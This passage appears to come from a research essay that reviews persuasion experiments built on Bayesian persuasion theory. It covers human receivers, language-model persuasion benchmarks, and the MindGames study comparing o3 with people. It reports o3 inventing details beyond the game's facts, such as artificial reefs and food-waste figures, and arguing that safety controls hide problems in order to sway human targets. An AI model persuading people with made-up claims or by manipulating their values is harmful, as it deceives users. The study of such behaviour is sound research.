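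The most detailed evidence on receivers comes from another version of the experiment, with 70 students, in which the rule always applied and the only messages were "red" and "blue". A Bayesian would guess red every time the evidence made red at least 50% likely, and never otherwise. In their supplement, Fréchette and colleagues report that receivers guessed red 57% of the time when red was at least 50% likely and 11% of the time when it was not. The evidence moved receivers in the right direction, but their guesses were far from a Bayesian's all-or-nothing pattern. Some guessed blue at least occasionally even when the message proved that the ball was red.

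The colour named in the message also affected their guesses. When the evidence favoured red, receivers guessed red 62% of the time if the message was "red" but only 38% of the time if it was "blue". (A "blue" message can favour red if the sender has set the sliders that way.) When the evidence favoured blue, the figures were 21% and 5%. The label makes no difference to a Bayesian who knows the rule. This pattern violates de Clippel and Zhang's condition, so even their more general theory does not fully cover these students.

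Individual receivers guessed more consistently than the averages suggest. Fréchette and colleagues estimated how likely red had to be before each receiver would guess it. A single threshold fitted every guess for 46% of receivers, and more than four-fifths of the guesses for 89%. But the thresholds varied widely. A quarter of receivers had thresholds within five percentage points of the one that a Bayesian's guesses would have produced, and a third were within ten. Some of the others were sceptical and needed more evidence than a Bayesian would to guess red, and some were gullible and needed less.

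Because of this variety, the conviction rate in the judge example drops less sharply for a population than for one person. Suppose half of all judges have a likelihood exponent of 0.9 and half have 1.1. The original investigation persuades only the second group, so the conviction rate falls to 30% instead of zero. A prosecutor who allowed for the first group could persuade everyone and get 57%. A persuader facing a mixed audience gains from leaving a margin above the Bayesian threshold, but a test with a single idealized listener doesn't show how large that margin should be.

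The mix of sceptical and gullible receivers also depended on the situation. In the version where senders could misreport the colour and the announced rule applied only 20% of the time, every receiver who departed from the Bayesian benchmark was gullible. This version most resembles talking to someone whose rule the listener can't check, and earlier experiments on such talk also found people too trusting. It is risky to assume that under-inference protects chatbot users just because it protected some students in a game with a published rule.

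Senders did fairly well. In the two-message version, sending no information earned the least against these receivers, revealing everything earned more, and revealing part of the truth earned the most, as the theory predicts. About 64% of the senders' strategies fell into the two groups closest to the best response. On average, though, senders revealed less than the theory predicts. The correlation between the ball's colour and a Bayesian's guess was 0.41 instead of the predicted 0.5. Fréchette and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders chose their rule as if they could change it later, and so failed to make "red" credible.

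Another version, with 72 students, made receivers harder to persuade. A correct guess of red now paid only 67 cents, so a Bayesian would guess red only if it was at least 75% likely. In theory, senders should respond by revealing more. The researchers measured this by how much higher a Bayesian's average belief in red would be when the ball was red than when it was blue. This difference was predicted to rise from 0.25 to 0.63, but it rose from 0.30 to 0.42, about a third of the predicted increase.

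Fréchette and colleagues summarise other experiments that made the task easier. Nguyen (2017) let senders choose from a short list of rules, and many chose the best one given how receivers behaved. Au and Li (2018) had senders choose the receiver's posterior directly, so she had no updating to do. Their results still departed from the standard theory, so faulty updating cannot fully explain such departures.

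Fréchette and colleagues considered replacing the receivers with a program that followed Bayes' rule but decided against it. They point out that senders choose messages based on how they expect people to interpret them, and that an automated receiver is hard to explain to participants. They add that with automated receivers, researchers would probably have missed the main finding on voluntary disclosure, that senders withhold more than the theory predicts. Their human receivers were not Bayesian, but they became more likely to guess red as the evidence for it increased. This was enough to test the direction of the theory's predictions, which was mostly right.

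### Language models in the receiver's place

AI researchers have built several tests of persuasion on this theory, usually with a language model instead of a Bayesian program as the receiver. In Li, Lin and colleagues' *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), language models play both sender and receiver in situations such as a professor recommending a student to an employer. The method states the commitment assumption in words, so the receiving model knows the sender's rule. Li and colleagues report that it reproduces the theory's results in the classic problems. This is a useful check on the method, but it involves no human receivers.

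In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) built a larger benchmark from 475 claims in collections of human arguments and debates. A receiving model rates a claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), reads one message or takes part in three rounds of persuasion, and rates the claim again. The sender's score is the average change in rating. With Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver, DeepSeek-R1 was the most persuasive of seven senders, scoring 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 over three rounds.

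Cheng and You cite research showing that language models can approximate Bayesian updating, but acknowledge that they are not perfectly rational receivers. The choice of receiver made a large difference:

| Receiver, with DeepSeek-R1 as the sender | Gain after one message | Gain after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |

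Llama was the hardest to persuade with one message, but Qwen was the hardest over three rounds. These differences between receivers are larger than most of the differences between senders, so a sender's score is hard to interpret without knowing which model was the receiver.

Some of the gains are also larger than the theory allows for Bayesian receivers. If a Bayesian receiver knows the sender's rule and starts from a correct prior, her belief can't move in the sender's favour on average. The sender could still raise her average answer on the seven-point scale by pushing her belief just past the boundary of the next answer, as the prosecutor does with the judge. But if the seven answers cover equal ranges of belief, this raises the average by less than one point. Gains of 1.27 and 1.48 points suggest that the models either didn't correctly account for how one-sided the sender was or started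 with too low a belief in the claims.

Cheng and You asked 45 people to check 149 transcripts and report that Llama's changes of opinion were reasonable in direction and size. The participants were judging the model's reactions, but nobody measured how much the same messages would have changed the participants' own opinions.

Senders in ordinary conversation can't prove they are following a rule. To get around this, the persuader in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its own honesty. It might tell a car buyer that if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance it will lie. This admission is meant to sound more credible than a claim of complete honesty, and it gives the buyer the numbers she needs to apply Bayes' rule. The persuader argues either with explicit calculations or in a conversational style without them. The comparison messages use ordinary persuasion,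 in one simple version and one with stronger rhetoric.

In one of their examples, a persuader leaves a margin for error. A farmer thinks a new technique has an 80% chance of working. He would gain 1 unit if it works and lose 5 if it doesn't, so he should accept only if the chance of success is at least 83%. The persuader always recommends the technique if it works and does so 30% of the time if it doesn't. A recommendation raises a Bayesian farmer's belief to 93%. A farmer who under-infers, with a likelihood exponent of 0.9, would still reach 92% and accept. But he would refuse if the persuader recommended the technique 80% of the time when it doesn't work, which is the highest rate at which a Bayesian would still accept.

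Language models played the receivers, and some were so agreeable that their answers are weak evidence about the message. When DeepSeek-V3.1 used the simple version of ordinary persuasion, Gemma-3-1B, a very small model, accepted 97% of its proposals, while a second copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 17%. Both receivers had instructions explaining Bayesian persuasion.

In another test, He and colleagues changed the calculations in the message. Receivers with the same instructions accepted 80% of proposals when the calculations were correct and 56% when they were wrong, but 75% when they were irrelevant to the decision. The researchers conclude that an air of authority contributed more to the persuader's success than sound Bayesian reasoning did. Receivers who read the conversational style of message underestimated how often the persuader would recommend a bad option, so even flawless updating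 would have led them to trust it too much.

Finally, He and colleagues asked 25 AI researchers, most of them graduate students, to compare pairs of messages without knowing which method had produced them. Four language models also judged the same styles. The table shows how often each judged the two Bayesian styles better than an alternative.

| Quality | People: conversational | People: with calculations | Models: conversational | Models: with calculations |
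|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | 41 | 45 | 38 | 29 |
| Emotional resonance | 46 | 21 | 69 | 10 |
| Credibility | 39 | 46 | 36 | 36 |
| Logical coherence | 41 | 53 | 20 | 55 |
| Fluency | 38 | 28 | 59 | 14 |

He and colleagues write that people valued the emotional appeal of the conversational style while the model judges favoured the structured logic of the calculations, but the votes only partly support this. The model judges had wider margins than people both in preferring the calculations for their logic and in preferring the conversational style for its emotional appeal. On persuasiveness itself, people leaned slightly toward the calculations and the models toward conversation. The researchers found no significant difference between the styles in the human votes, so the clearest disagreement is that the models had much stronger preferences. The human raters chose the message that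 seemed more persuasive to them as readers and had no offer of their own to accept or refuse.

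## What happened when one persuasion task was run on a rational bot and on people?

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindGames, a game in which a persuader tries to talk a target into choosing one of three policy proposals. In that study the target was always an idealized listener, a program called the rational bot. A 2026 paper by Moore and colleagues also used human targets. When persuaders had to find out for themselves what the target knew and wanted, people were far better than OpenAI's model o3 at persuading the bot. But with human targets, o3 won more of its games than people did.

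The team built MindGames to study Theory of Mind, which researchers usually test with questions about a story. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, someone moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. A language model might answer correctly because it has read many similar stories. In MindGames, the player has to change someone's choice by using an understanding of their beliefs and desires, an ability the researchers call planning theory of mind.

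### One game, nine facts

Each of the three proposals raises, lowers or has no effect on three attributes, so there are nine facts in all. In one of the five scenarios, the proposals are policies on language models, and the attributes are development speed, public trust, and safety and control. The other scenarios concern the Moon's resources, ocean energy, education and school lunches. The persuader sees all nine facts and is told to promote one proposal. The target sees only five of the facts. It likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute. It gives a proposal a point for every effect it welcomes, subtracts one for every effect it dislikes, and chooses the proposal with the highest total.

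The game below uses the four missing facts from one of Moore and colleagues' examples and five invented facts. The persuader wants the target to choose A.

| Attribute | Target's attitude | Proposal A | Proposal B | Proposal C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development speed | Dislikes | Lowers (target doesn't know) | Lowers (target doesn't know) | Raises (target doesn't know) |
| Public trust | Likes | No effect | Raises (target doesn't know) | Raises |
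| Safety and control | Indifferent | Raises | No effect | Lowers |

The target's totals change as it learns more:

| What the target knows | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five starting facts | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A lowers development speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that C raises development speed | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All nine facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

To get the bot to choose A, the persuader has to reveal one good fact about A and one bad fact about C, and keep quiet about the two facts that favour B. Just praising A produces a tie with C, and the bot settles ties in favour of the proposal it preferred first. If the persuader reveals everything, the bot chooses B. Everything the persuader says can be true. A bot that chooses A is better off than it would have been with C, but worse off than with full information.

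The researchers used a constraint solver, a program that searches for cases meeting a set of conditions, to generate 10,000 games with this structure. They drew 100 of them for the study.

### How the bot listens and answers

The bot is a naive listener that treats a missing fact as no effect. A Bayesian who thought an increase and a decrease were equally likely would also expect no effect on average. An informed listener, however, might take the persuader's silence about B as a hint that B is worth examining.

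The language model GPT-4o identifies the facts disclosed and questions asked in each message to the bot. The bot then gives a scripted reply that repeats the disclosed facts, truthfully answers questions about what it knows, what it likes and which proposal it prefers, and volunteers nothing else. If a message contains neither a fact nor a question, the reply begins "I am a perfectly rational agent." When Moore and colleagues had a person check 74 messages, GPT-4o agreed with the checker 89% of the time about disclosures and 95% of the time about questions. It missed disclosures in 8 of the 34 messages where the checker found one, and it never reported one that the checker had not found. The bot may therefore never have received some of the facts that persuaders stated.

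The persuader went first and had eight messages of at most 300 characters each. Human persuaders earned $15 an hour plus $1 for each success, and didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. They were warned in the instructions that the other player might lack some information and that revealing certain facts might change its preferences.

In the revealed condition, the persuader's screen shows what the target knows and how it feels about each attribute. A careful persuader can work out which two facts to share and win with a single message. The hidden condition takes some planning, because the persuader doesn't see this information and must realise what it is missing, ask for it, and hold back the facts until the target answers.

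Choosing one of three proposals might suggest a chance success rate of 33%, but the bot never chooses at random. The researchers instead imagined a persuader who reveals facts at random. Two of the nine facts are needed, two are harmful and five make no difference. If the persuader draws n facts, with repeats allowed, the probability of winning is:

P(win) = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The second is the chance that both useful facts come up, given that the harmful ones do not. With six draws these are 22% and 34%, which multiply to 7.5%. Any other number of draws gives a lower chance, so 7.5% is the best random disclosure can achieve. The researchers rounded it up to 10% for their tests with the bot.

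### The first study

In 2025, Moore and colleagues recruited 124 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Participants persuaded the bot in 29% of 202 games in the hidden condition and 22% of 199 games in the revealed condition, a difference that was not significant. The players in the two conditions were also recruited at different times, because an error forced the team to rerun the revealed condition later. Success varied widely between people, with some winning every game they played and others winning none.

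OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, won 78% of its revealed games. In the hidden condition, its success rate was 11 percentage points lower than people's and not significantly above 10%. It typically disclosed more than two facts in its first message, while people disclosed half a fact on average and asked more questions. People's success rate rose from 0% after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight. The language models did about as well after one message as after eight.

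The team then changed the hidden condition to see what o1-preview was missing. Its success rate rose from about 20% to 60% when the prompt included a transcript of a well-played game, and to 80% when the model had to pick its moves from a menu that listed questions as well as disclosures. Each variant had only 20 games, but the large improvements suggest that o1-preview could use the target's answers well once something prompted it to ask.

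### Three experiments with o3

For the 2026 paper, Moore and colleagues repeated the bot experiment with o3, a stronger reasoning model from April 2025, and compared the model with the people from the first study. They then ran two experiments with human targets.

In the role-play experiment, people replaced the bot as targets. Each target received a set of likes and dislikes and five of the nine facts, and earned $1 for choosing the proposal that best served the assigned values. The 152 participants included both persuaders and targets. In the last experiment, with 79 participants, the targets kept their own values. They first answered a survey about whether they would like each attribute to increase or decrease, and the researchers used the answers to pick a suitable game. A persuader could also win by changing what the target cared about.

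The table gives success rates and the number of games they are based on. For human targets, it includes only the games left after the researchers excluded more than half, mainly because the target's first choice did not fit the assigned or surveyed values.

| Target | Target's state of mind | Human persuaders | o3 | Significantly better persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 29% of 202 | 6% of about 200 | People |
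| Rational bot | Revealed | 22% of 199 | 65% of about 200 | o3 |
| People playing assigned values | Hidden | 34% of 44 | 51% of 43 | Neither |
| People playing assigned values | Revealed | 35% of 62 | 66% of 35 | o3 |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 37% of 57 | 43% of 23 | Neither |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 54% of 48 | 94% of 18 | o3 |

Moore and colleagues write in their abstract that language models outperformed human persuaders "across all conditions" with human targets. The percentages are all consistent with this, but neither of o3's leads in the hidden condition was significant under the planned analysis (p = 0.10 in the role-play and 0.58 with people's own values). The lead with people's own values became significant when the team restored the games it had excluded for a mismatched first choice.

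Human persuaders lost most or all of their advantage over o3 when the targets were people instead of the bot. That change is much better established than o3's lead with people. A rough calculation that treats every game as independent puts the human advantage with the bot, with states hidden, between 16 and 30 percentage points. For the role-play, the same calculation gives a range from a 3-point human advantage to a 38-point o3 advantage. For targets with their own values, the range is wider, from a 17-point human advantage to a 30-point o3 advantage, so that experiment adds less evidence.

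The 94% win rate comes from 17 wins in 18 games, with an uncertainty range of about 74% to 99%. o3's lead over people in that condition had a p-value of 0.013, which rises to 0.051 after correcting for testing seven hypotheses. The corresponding lead in the role-play remains statistically significant after the same correction.

Both kinds of persuader also beat the 7.5% baseline with human targets, but this is weak evidence of persuasion because the baseline comes from the bot's rule, which people don't have to follow. Targets who ignored every message would choose the persuader's proposal a third of the time if they picked at random, about as often as human persuaders won in the hidden condition, and never if they kept their first choice. Without a group of targets who received no persuasion, we can't tell where between these figures the real baseline lies.

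### Questions asked and facts disclosed

The persuaders' messages show how differently they played. The researchers counted how many facts the persuader disclosed in each game and how often the persuader asked what the target knew or valued.

| Target | Target's state of mind | Human persuaders: questions | Human persuaders: disclosures | o3: questions | o3: disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
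| Rational bot | Hidden | 6.1 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| People playing assigned values | Hidden | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| People playing assigned values | Revealed | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 4.9 |

In the hidden condition, people playing against the bot asked many questions and then disclosed between two and three facts, close to the two they needed, while o3 disclosed more than five. Its 6% win rate was about the same as the 7.4% expected from a persuader who disclosed five facts at random.

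In one published game, o3 opened by praising a proposal because it would speed up language models and raise public trust. It did not ask whether the bot wanted either until its fourth message, and the bot replied that it disliked both. o3 kept arguing and lost. In another game, a human persuader began by asking the bot which proposal it was choosing and what it liked. The bot disliked student achievement, teacher satisfaction and economic competitiveness, a combination few people would guess. The persuader soon pointed out that proposal A would lower competitiveness while C would raise it, and the bot switched to A.

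Both o3 and the human persuaders asked far fewer questions when their targets were human. In the hidden role-play games, o3 asked a question in fewer than half its games on average, and still won 51% of them. Its messages averaged about 250 characters, near the limit, while human persuaders' averaged about 90. Human persuaders disclosed an average of 1.9 facts per game in that condition, fewer than the two that would have moved the bot, but still won a third of their games.

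Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can succeed without planned reasoning about the target's mind. The evidence for this is good in o3's case, because it asked little and disclosed a lot with both the bot and people, and this approach failed with the bot but worked with people. They also suggest that o3 has a different kind of Theory of Mind from people, one that associates certain arguments with success but has no model of how beliefs and desires cause choices. This second claim is less secure because, as the researchers point out, o3 might have failed for other reasons, such as poor planning over several messages or being unused to a partner who volunteers nothing. The first study's menu experiment favours such explanations, at least for o1-preview. If a list of permitted moves is enough to make a model ask the right questions and use the answers, it may fail without the list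 because it doesn't think to ask.

Showing human persuaders exactly what the target knew and wanted did not significantly improve their success with any of the three kinds of target. This is also puzzling if their main difficulty is reasoning about the target. Many people may have struggled more with the game's arithmetic, which involves up to seventeen pieces of information, than with reasoning about the other player.

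### Which of the bot's results carried over

The ranking of the two persuaders carried over from the bot to human targets only when the persuaders could see the target's state of mind. In this revealed condition, o3 beat human persuaders with all three kinds of target. In the hidden condition, o3 was much weaker than human persuaders against the bot, but the results with human targets did not support that ranking. A chatbot talking to a stranger is closer to the hidden condition, while one that has stored months of a user's conversations is closer to the revealed condition, where the bot was a better guide to the results with people.

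The bot's errors in *size* were largest where they mattered most for the ranking. In the hidden condition, o3's success rate against the bot was 6%, which was 45 points lower than against people playing assigned values and 37 points lower than against people with their own. For human persuaders in the same condition, the bot's figure was within 5 and 8 points, respectively. The close match in the revealed condition, where o3 won 65% of its games against the bot and 66% against people playing assigned values, is a coincidence. When the researchers ran a replay, applying the bot's rule to the transcripts of those conversations with people, the bot would have chosen o3's proposal in only 17% of them.

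The direction of one effect did carry over from the bot to people. Revealing the target's state of mind raised o3's success by 59 points with the bot, 15 points in the role-play and 51 points with people's own values. The rise in the role-play was not significant, and the rise with people's own values was significant only under the planned exclusions. For human persuaders, the changes in the same three settings were −7, +1 and +17 points. None was significant, so there was no clear human effect that results with the bot could have predicted.

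The mechanism of persuasion did not carry over from the bot to people. Only facts can move the bot, and a persuader can reliably find the right ones only by asking what the bot values. Preventing a model from asking users what they value would protect the rational bot from a persuader that depended on such questions, but it would hardly have protected o3's human targets in the hidden condition, since o3 asked them almost nothing.

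### Would newer models do the same?

No one appears to have published a run of MindGames with a model newer than o3, and no other team seems to have repeated the experiments with human targets. The contrast between the bot and people is therefore a finding about one model from April 2025, and far stronger models have come out since.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest newer evidence, though it uses a different game. Six language models and 40 people tried to give fictional characters specified beliefs without talking to them, by moving characters and objects from room to room. To make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, for example, the player can let him see her there, send him out and then move her. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to outperform people.

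Slater and colleagues also compared acting with answering questions, the contrast that had motivated MindGames. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only 209 of the 440 tasks that involved a false belief when it had to act, but it answered every question correctly for 355 of the equivalent stories. GPT-5 completed 350 of the tasks and answered every question correctly for 338 of the stories. So at least one newer model can plan changes to what others believe about as well as it can answer questions about their beliefs.

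This does not show how GPT-5 would treat the rational bot, because the player has nothing to ask the characters. They go wherever the player sends them, and their beliefs follow from what the player has let them see. The task is therefore like the revealed condition of MindGames, where o1-preview and o3 were already ahead of people. It is unclear whether newer models ask a partner that volunteers nothing what it knows and wants before they start to argue. If they do, they will probably beat people at persuading the bot in the hidden condition too. The bot and human targets would then rank the persuaders in the same order, even though the bot would be no more like a person than before.

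## Why did people agree where the rational bot did not?

To find out why people were easier to persuade than the bot, Moore and colleagues replayed the games that had human targets. They applied the bot's rule to each person's values and starting facts, then added every fact the persuader disclosed. Under that rule, the persuaders would have lost nearly all of these games.

| Target | Target's state of mind | Persuader | Persuaded the person | Would have persuaded the bot |
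|---|---|---|---|---|
| People playing assigned values | Hidden | Human | 34% | 2% |
| People playing assigned values | Hidden | o3 | 51% | 2% |
| People playing assigned values | Revealed | Human | 35% | 0% |
| People playing assigned values | Revealed | o3 | 66% | 17% |
| People with their own values | Both conditions | Human | 45% | 4% |
| People with their own values | Both conditions | o3 | 66% | 12% |

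The person and the replayed bot had the same facts about the proposals, so people must have weighed those facts differently or responded to something else in the messages.

The replay does not show how well these persuaders would have done playing the bot live, because they could have seen its answers and adapted to them. Human persuaders who played the bot live won 29% of their hidden games.

### Volunteered information

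Unlike the bot, people often say what they know and want without waiting for a question, as Grice's account of cooperative conversation predicts. In one hidden game about school lunches, the target responded to o3's opening message by naming the proposal she preferred. She then pointed out, unasked, that it would improve animal welfare and keep student choice high.

Persuaders asked people fewer questions than they asked the bot, but people disclosed about as many facts as the bot did, and slightly more in o3's hidden games. The researchers divide the persuader's task into finding out the target's state of mind and working out which facts will change the target's choice. o3 was poor at the first part and good at the second, so a talkative target would help o3 more than it would help a human persuader.

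This may explain why o3 needed so few questions, but it can't explain why the bot wasn't persuaded in the replay. If o3 had used what people told it to pick the right facts, those facts would have persuaded the bot too. As Moore and colleagues acknowledge, people must also have been open to kinds of persuasion that don't work on the bot.

### Ties

The bot settles ties in favour of its first choice, but nobody told the human targets to do the same. A person who finds A and C equally good might reasonably pick the one the other player wants, as Kamenica and Gentzkow assume a receiver will.

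The bot's tie rule makes the bot much harder to persuade. In the previous section's example game, the persuader needs a second fact only because of this rule. By the researchers' formula, a persuader who reveals five facts at random, with repeats allowed, wins 7.4% of the time. If ties went to the persuader, the same random disclosures would win that game 47% of the time.

In the role-play, people made the same choice as the replayed bot in 61% of games. In another 20% they chose differently, but the two choices had equal totals on the facts the target knew. Ties therefore account for about half of the disagreements, and something else must explain the remaining 19% of games.

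The bot's success rate in the replay was lower in tied games. The bot's own rule makes persuasion rare in those games however people behave, so the lower rate is not evidence that people were still following their assigned values, although Moore and colleagues take it as a sign that they were.

### Changed values

A persuader can change people's likes and dislikes but not the bot's, and o3 sometimes seemed to be trying to do so. In one role-play game, it wrote that tight safety controls often hide problems, which is a reason to care less about safety rather than a fact about any proposal.

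Changes of this kind should be more common when people use their own values. In the experiment where they did, the gap between the real and replayed success rates was larger, at 41 points for human persuaders and 54 for o3, compared with 34 and 49 in the role-play. Moore and colleagues infer that persuaders were probably changing how much targets cared about each attribute. However, given the number of games, these differences of seven and five points could be due to chance.

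These differences between people and the bot could also reflect errors in measuring people's values. The survey offered five answers, from "decreased a lot" to "increased a lot", and the researchers reduced these to dislike, indifference and like. The bot therefore gives a strong preference and a mild one the same weight. One target told o3 that the health of the oceans was the most important thing to them. Such a person could disagree with the bot without having changed their values. A second survey after the conversation would have helped separate the two explanations.

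### Claims outside the nine facts

The bot responds only to the nine facts about the proposals, but o3 told people much more. When a target asked how an ocean-energy proposal would help marine life, o3 described turbine frames that act as artificial reefs and a restoration fund worth 2% of project revenue. It told the school-lunch target that extra menu options would waste 15–20% of the food and cancel out the savings. None of these details was among the nine facts, and both targets chose o3's proposal.

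o3 tried something similar on the bot. Late in one game, it claimed that its proposal's effect on safety was about three times as large as the other effects, and calculated that the proposal therefore came out best. The bot gave its stock reply about being perfectly rational. A naive listener able to process such claims would have believed them and might well have switched. Some of what looks like susceptibility to rhetoric may therefore be ordinary updating on false information that the bot was not built to receive.

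Moore and colleagues also suggest that o3 won people over by "flooding conversations with information disclosures", but their own check gives this little support. They added the number of different facts disclosed and the average length of the persuader's messages to their statistical model of persuasion success. The number of facts did not predict success with either kind of human target. In the role-play, longer messages were associated with *less* success (p = 0.012), and o3 kept its lead after these measures were added. o3's messages were nearly three times as long as people's, so the effect of length is hard to separate from the effects of o3's other qualities. The count of facts also leaves out information beyond the nine facts, such as the artificial reefs.

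Studies that count every checkable claim find a much stronger link between the number of claims and persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and a constrained version made about 12. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive impact across the human and AI conditions, and the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also reports that the number of claims was the best predictor of a model's persuasiveness, and that the models making the most claims tended to be less accurate. These are correlations, and a persuader who makes more claims may also differ in other ways.

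### Two routes to persuasion

Moore and colleagues relate their results to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. It holds that a message can persuade people either because they think through its arguments (the central route) or because they rely on cues such as the speaker's credibility or the feelings the message arouses (the peripheral route). *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the route depends on how motivated and able someone is to think about the message, which depends on factors such as personal relevance and prior knowledge.

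The number of arguments can itself be a peripheral cue. According to *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), even superficial arguments can seem credible to distracted people when there are many of them. Confidence is another cue, and *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that language models expressed more conviction and hedged less than human persuaders who were paid to succeed. The models' advantage may not last, because they became less persuasive as the experiment went on and the human persuaders did not.

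The bot has no peripheral route. Moore and colleagues suggest that people may also outperform o3 with reflective human targets, because people can tailor their arguments to a listener who examines them closely. They have not tested this, and their data do not show which route their targets used. The finding that inaccurate claims persuade does not identify the route either, because both false and true claims will persuade someone who thinks hard about an argument but can't check its facts.

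### Did people make mistakes?

Moore and colleagues argue that human error did not cause o3's success in the role-play. They report that people chose as well as the bot in 81% of games (the 61% where the two agreed and the 20% with ties) and better than the bot in the other 19%. But these figures combine two ways of scoring a choice, because the ties are based on the facts the target had received and the 19% on all nine facts.

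The bot always picks the proposal with the highest total on the facts disclosed. If a person chose differently and the two proposals were not tied, the person must have picked one with a lower total on those facts. By the bot's standard, people therefore made a mistake in 19% of games, and the mistake happened to turn out well.

The design of the game made such luck likely. Given all nine facts, the target's original choice is never the best proposal. In the example game it is the worst of the three, so a target who abandons it for any reason does better than a bot that keeps it. Scoring by all nine facts therefore can't distinguish good judgment from a willingness to agree with whatever the other player says.

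The targets' pay fits this explanation. They could earn $1 per game for making the optimal choice, but their average bonus was $0.09. If the optimal choice had been the best one given the disclosed facts, people who did as well as the bot in 81% of games should have earned far more. The low average makes sense if the researchers paid for the best choice given all nine facts. The persuader did not want the target to choose that proposal, and the bot would seldom have found it either.

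Agreeing with the persuader may still have been sensible. The targets' screens told them to "listen to the other player to help make your choice". A target who took the other player for a well-informed adviser had reason to treat the recommendation itself as evidence, whereas the bot gives recommendations no weight. People might have been warier if they had known the persuader's aim. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of 1,500 conversations on 60 issues, found that chatbots persuade people less when people are told that the chatbot intends to persuade them.

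### The games the researchers left out

Before reading any messages, each target chose a proposal using only the starting facts. The researchers kept a game only if this choice matched the bot's, so they dropped 182 of the 366 completed role-play games and 224 of the 370 games in which people used their own values.

The bot's rule predicted targets' first choice in 50% of the role-play games and 39% of the games with people's own values, when random guessing would have been right a third of the time. This may be the clearest evidence in the study that the bot is a poor model of people. Persuaders had not yet written anything, so neither their rhetoric nor the amount they wrote can explain the mismatch. Some targets may have misread the task or made arithmetic mistakes. Others may have used common sense to fill in missing facts, where the bot assumes no effect. Perhaps they supposed that a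 proposal to expand ocean energy would also bring jobs to the coast.

Because of the exclusions, the replay also compares the bot with the people who resembled it most. Agreement between people and the bot would probably have been below 61% if the researchers had kept every game.

Some of the remaining targets may have matched the bot by luck. If every role-play target either followed the rule perfectly or guessed, a 50% match rate would require only a quarter of them to follow the rule, and guessers would be the targets in half of the remaining games. If the guessers guessed again at the end, persuaders would win a third of the guessers' games, or one in six of all remaining games, without persuading anyone.

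Guessing can't be the main explanation, though. Guessers would pick the third proposal as often as the persuader's, but people who disagreed with the bot almost always sided with the persuader. People disagreed with the bot in 39% of games, which nearly matches the gap of about 40 points between the persuaders' real and replayed success rates across the whole role-play.

The exclusions also complicate the comparison between o3 and human persuaders. In the experiment with people's own values, the researchers dropped 49% of the games with human persuaders and 75% of those with o3, which left only 41 games with o3. o3 can't have caused the difference in exclusion rates, because targets made their first choice before it wrote anything. The two groups of targets must have differed from the start, by chance or for some other reason.

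Moore and colleagues repeated their analysis with the excluded games restored, and o3 still did better than human persuaders in both conditions of both experiments. In the hidden role-play games, its lead had a p-value of 0.048, or 0.19 after correcting for testing several hypotheses. But in some of the restored games, the target had already chosen the persuader's proposal, so the persuader could win without changing the target's mind.

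### Was the problem o3, the bot or the classifier?

Moore and colleagues suggest that poor memory for what the target knows, as well as weak planning and an unhelpful partner, may have caused o3's failure against the bot. The first study found signs of a planning problem in o1-preview. When Moore and colleagues hinted that it might ask about the target's preferences, it asked more questions but did not win more games. In about an eighth of the games where the bot's state of mind was hidden, o1-preview also revealed so much that the bot chose the proposal that was best for the bot. This almost never happened when o1-preview could see the bot's state of mind.

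The replay keeps the persuader's messages as they are and changes only the target, so neither weak planning nor an unhelpful bot can explain its result. Errors by GPT-4o in identifying disclosures could affect it. In the researchers' check, GPT-4o missed whole messages about a quarter of the time. If it missed individual facts at the same rate, it would register both of the facts the bot needs 58% of the time, and o3's replayed success rate in the hidden role-play might really be 4% instead of 2%. GPT-4o would have had to miss about four facts in five to reduce a true rate of 51% to 2%.

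An experiment could separate these explanations by changing the bot one feature at a time. One version would begin by stating its information and preferences. If o3 failed only because it didn't ask for these, its success rate in the hidden condition should rise from 6% to about the 65% it achieved in the revealed condition. A second version would not volunteer them but would reply in a friendly, natural way, to test whether the stock replies were the obstacle. A third would settle ties in the persuader's favour.

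An experiment with human targets could randomly assign o3 either to write freely or to select facts from a list. If people agreed just as often when they saw only listed facts, invented details and confident prose could not be the main cause. The list could include facts that make no difference to the target's choice. A person following the central route should ignore these, while someone swayed by the number of facts would find them persuasive. Telling half of the targets that the other player is promoting one proposal would test how much their agreement depends on trust. Some targets should choose twice without receiving any messages, to show how often people switch to the persuader's proposal on their own.

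## Can a simulated listener's false beliefs measure deception?

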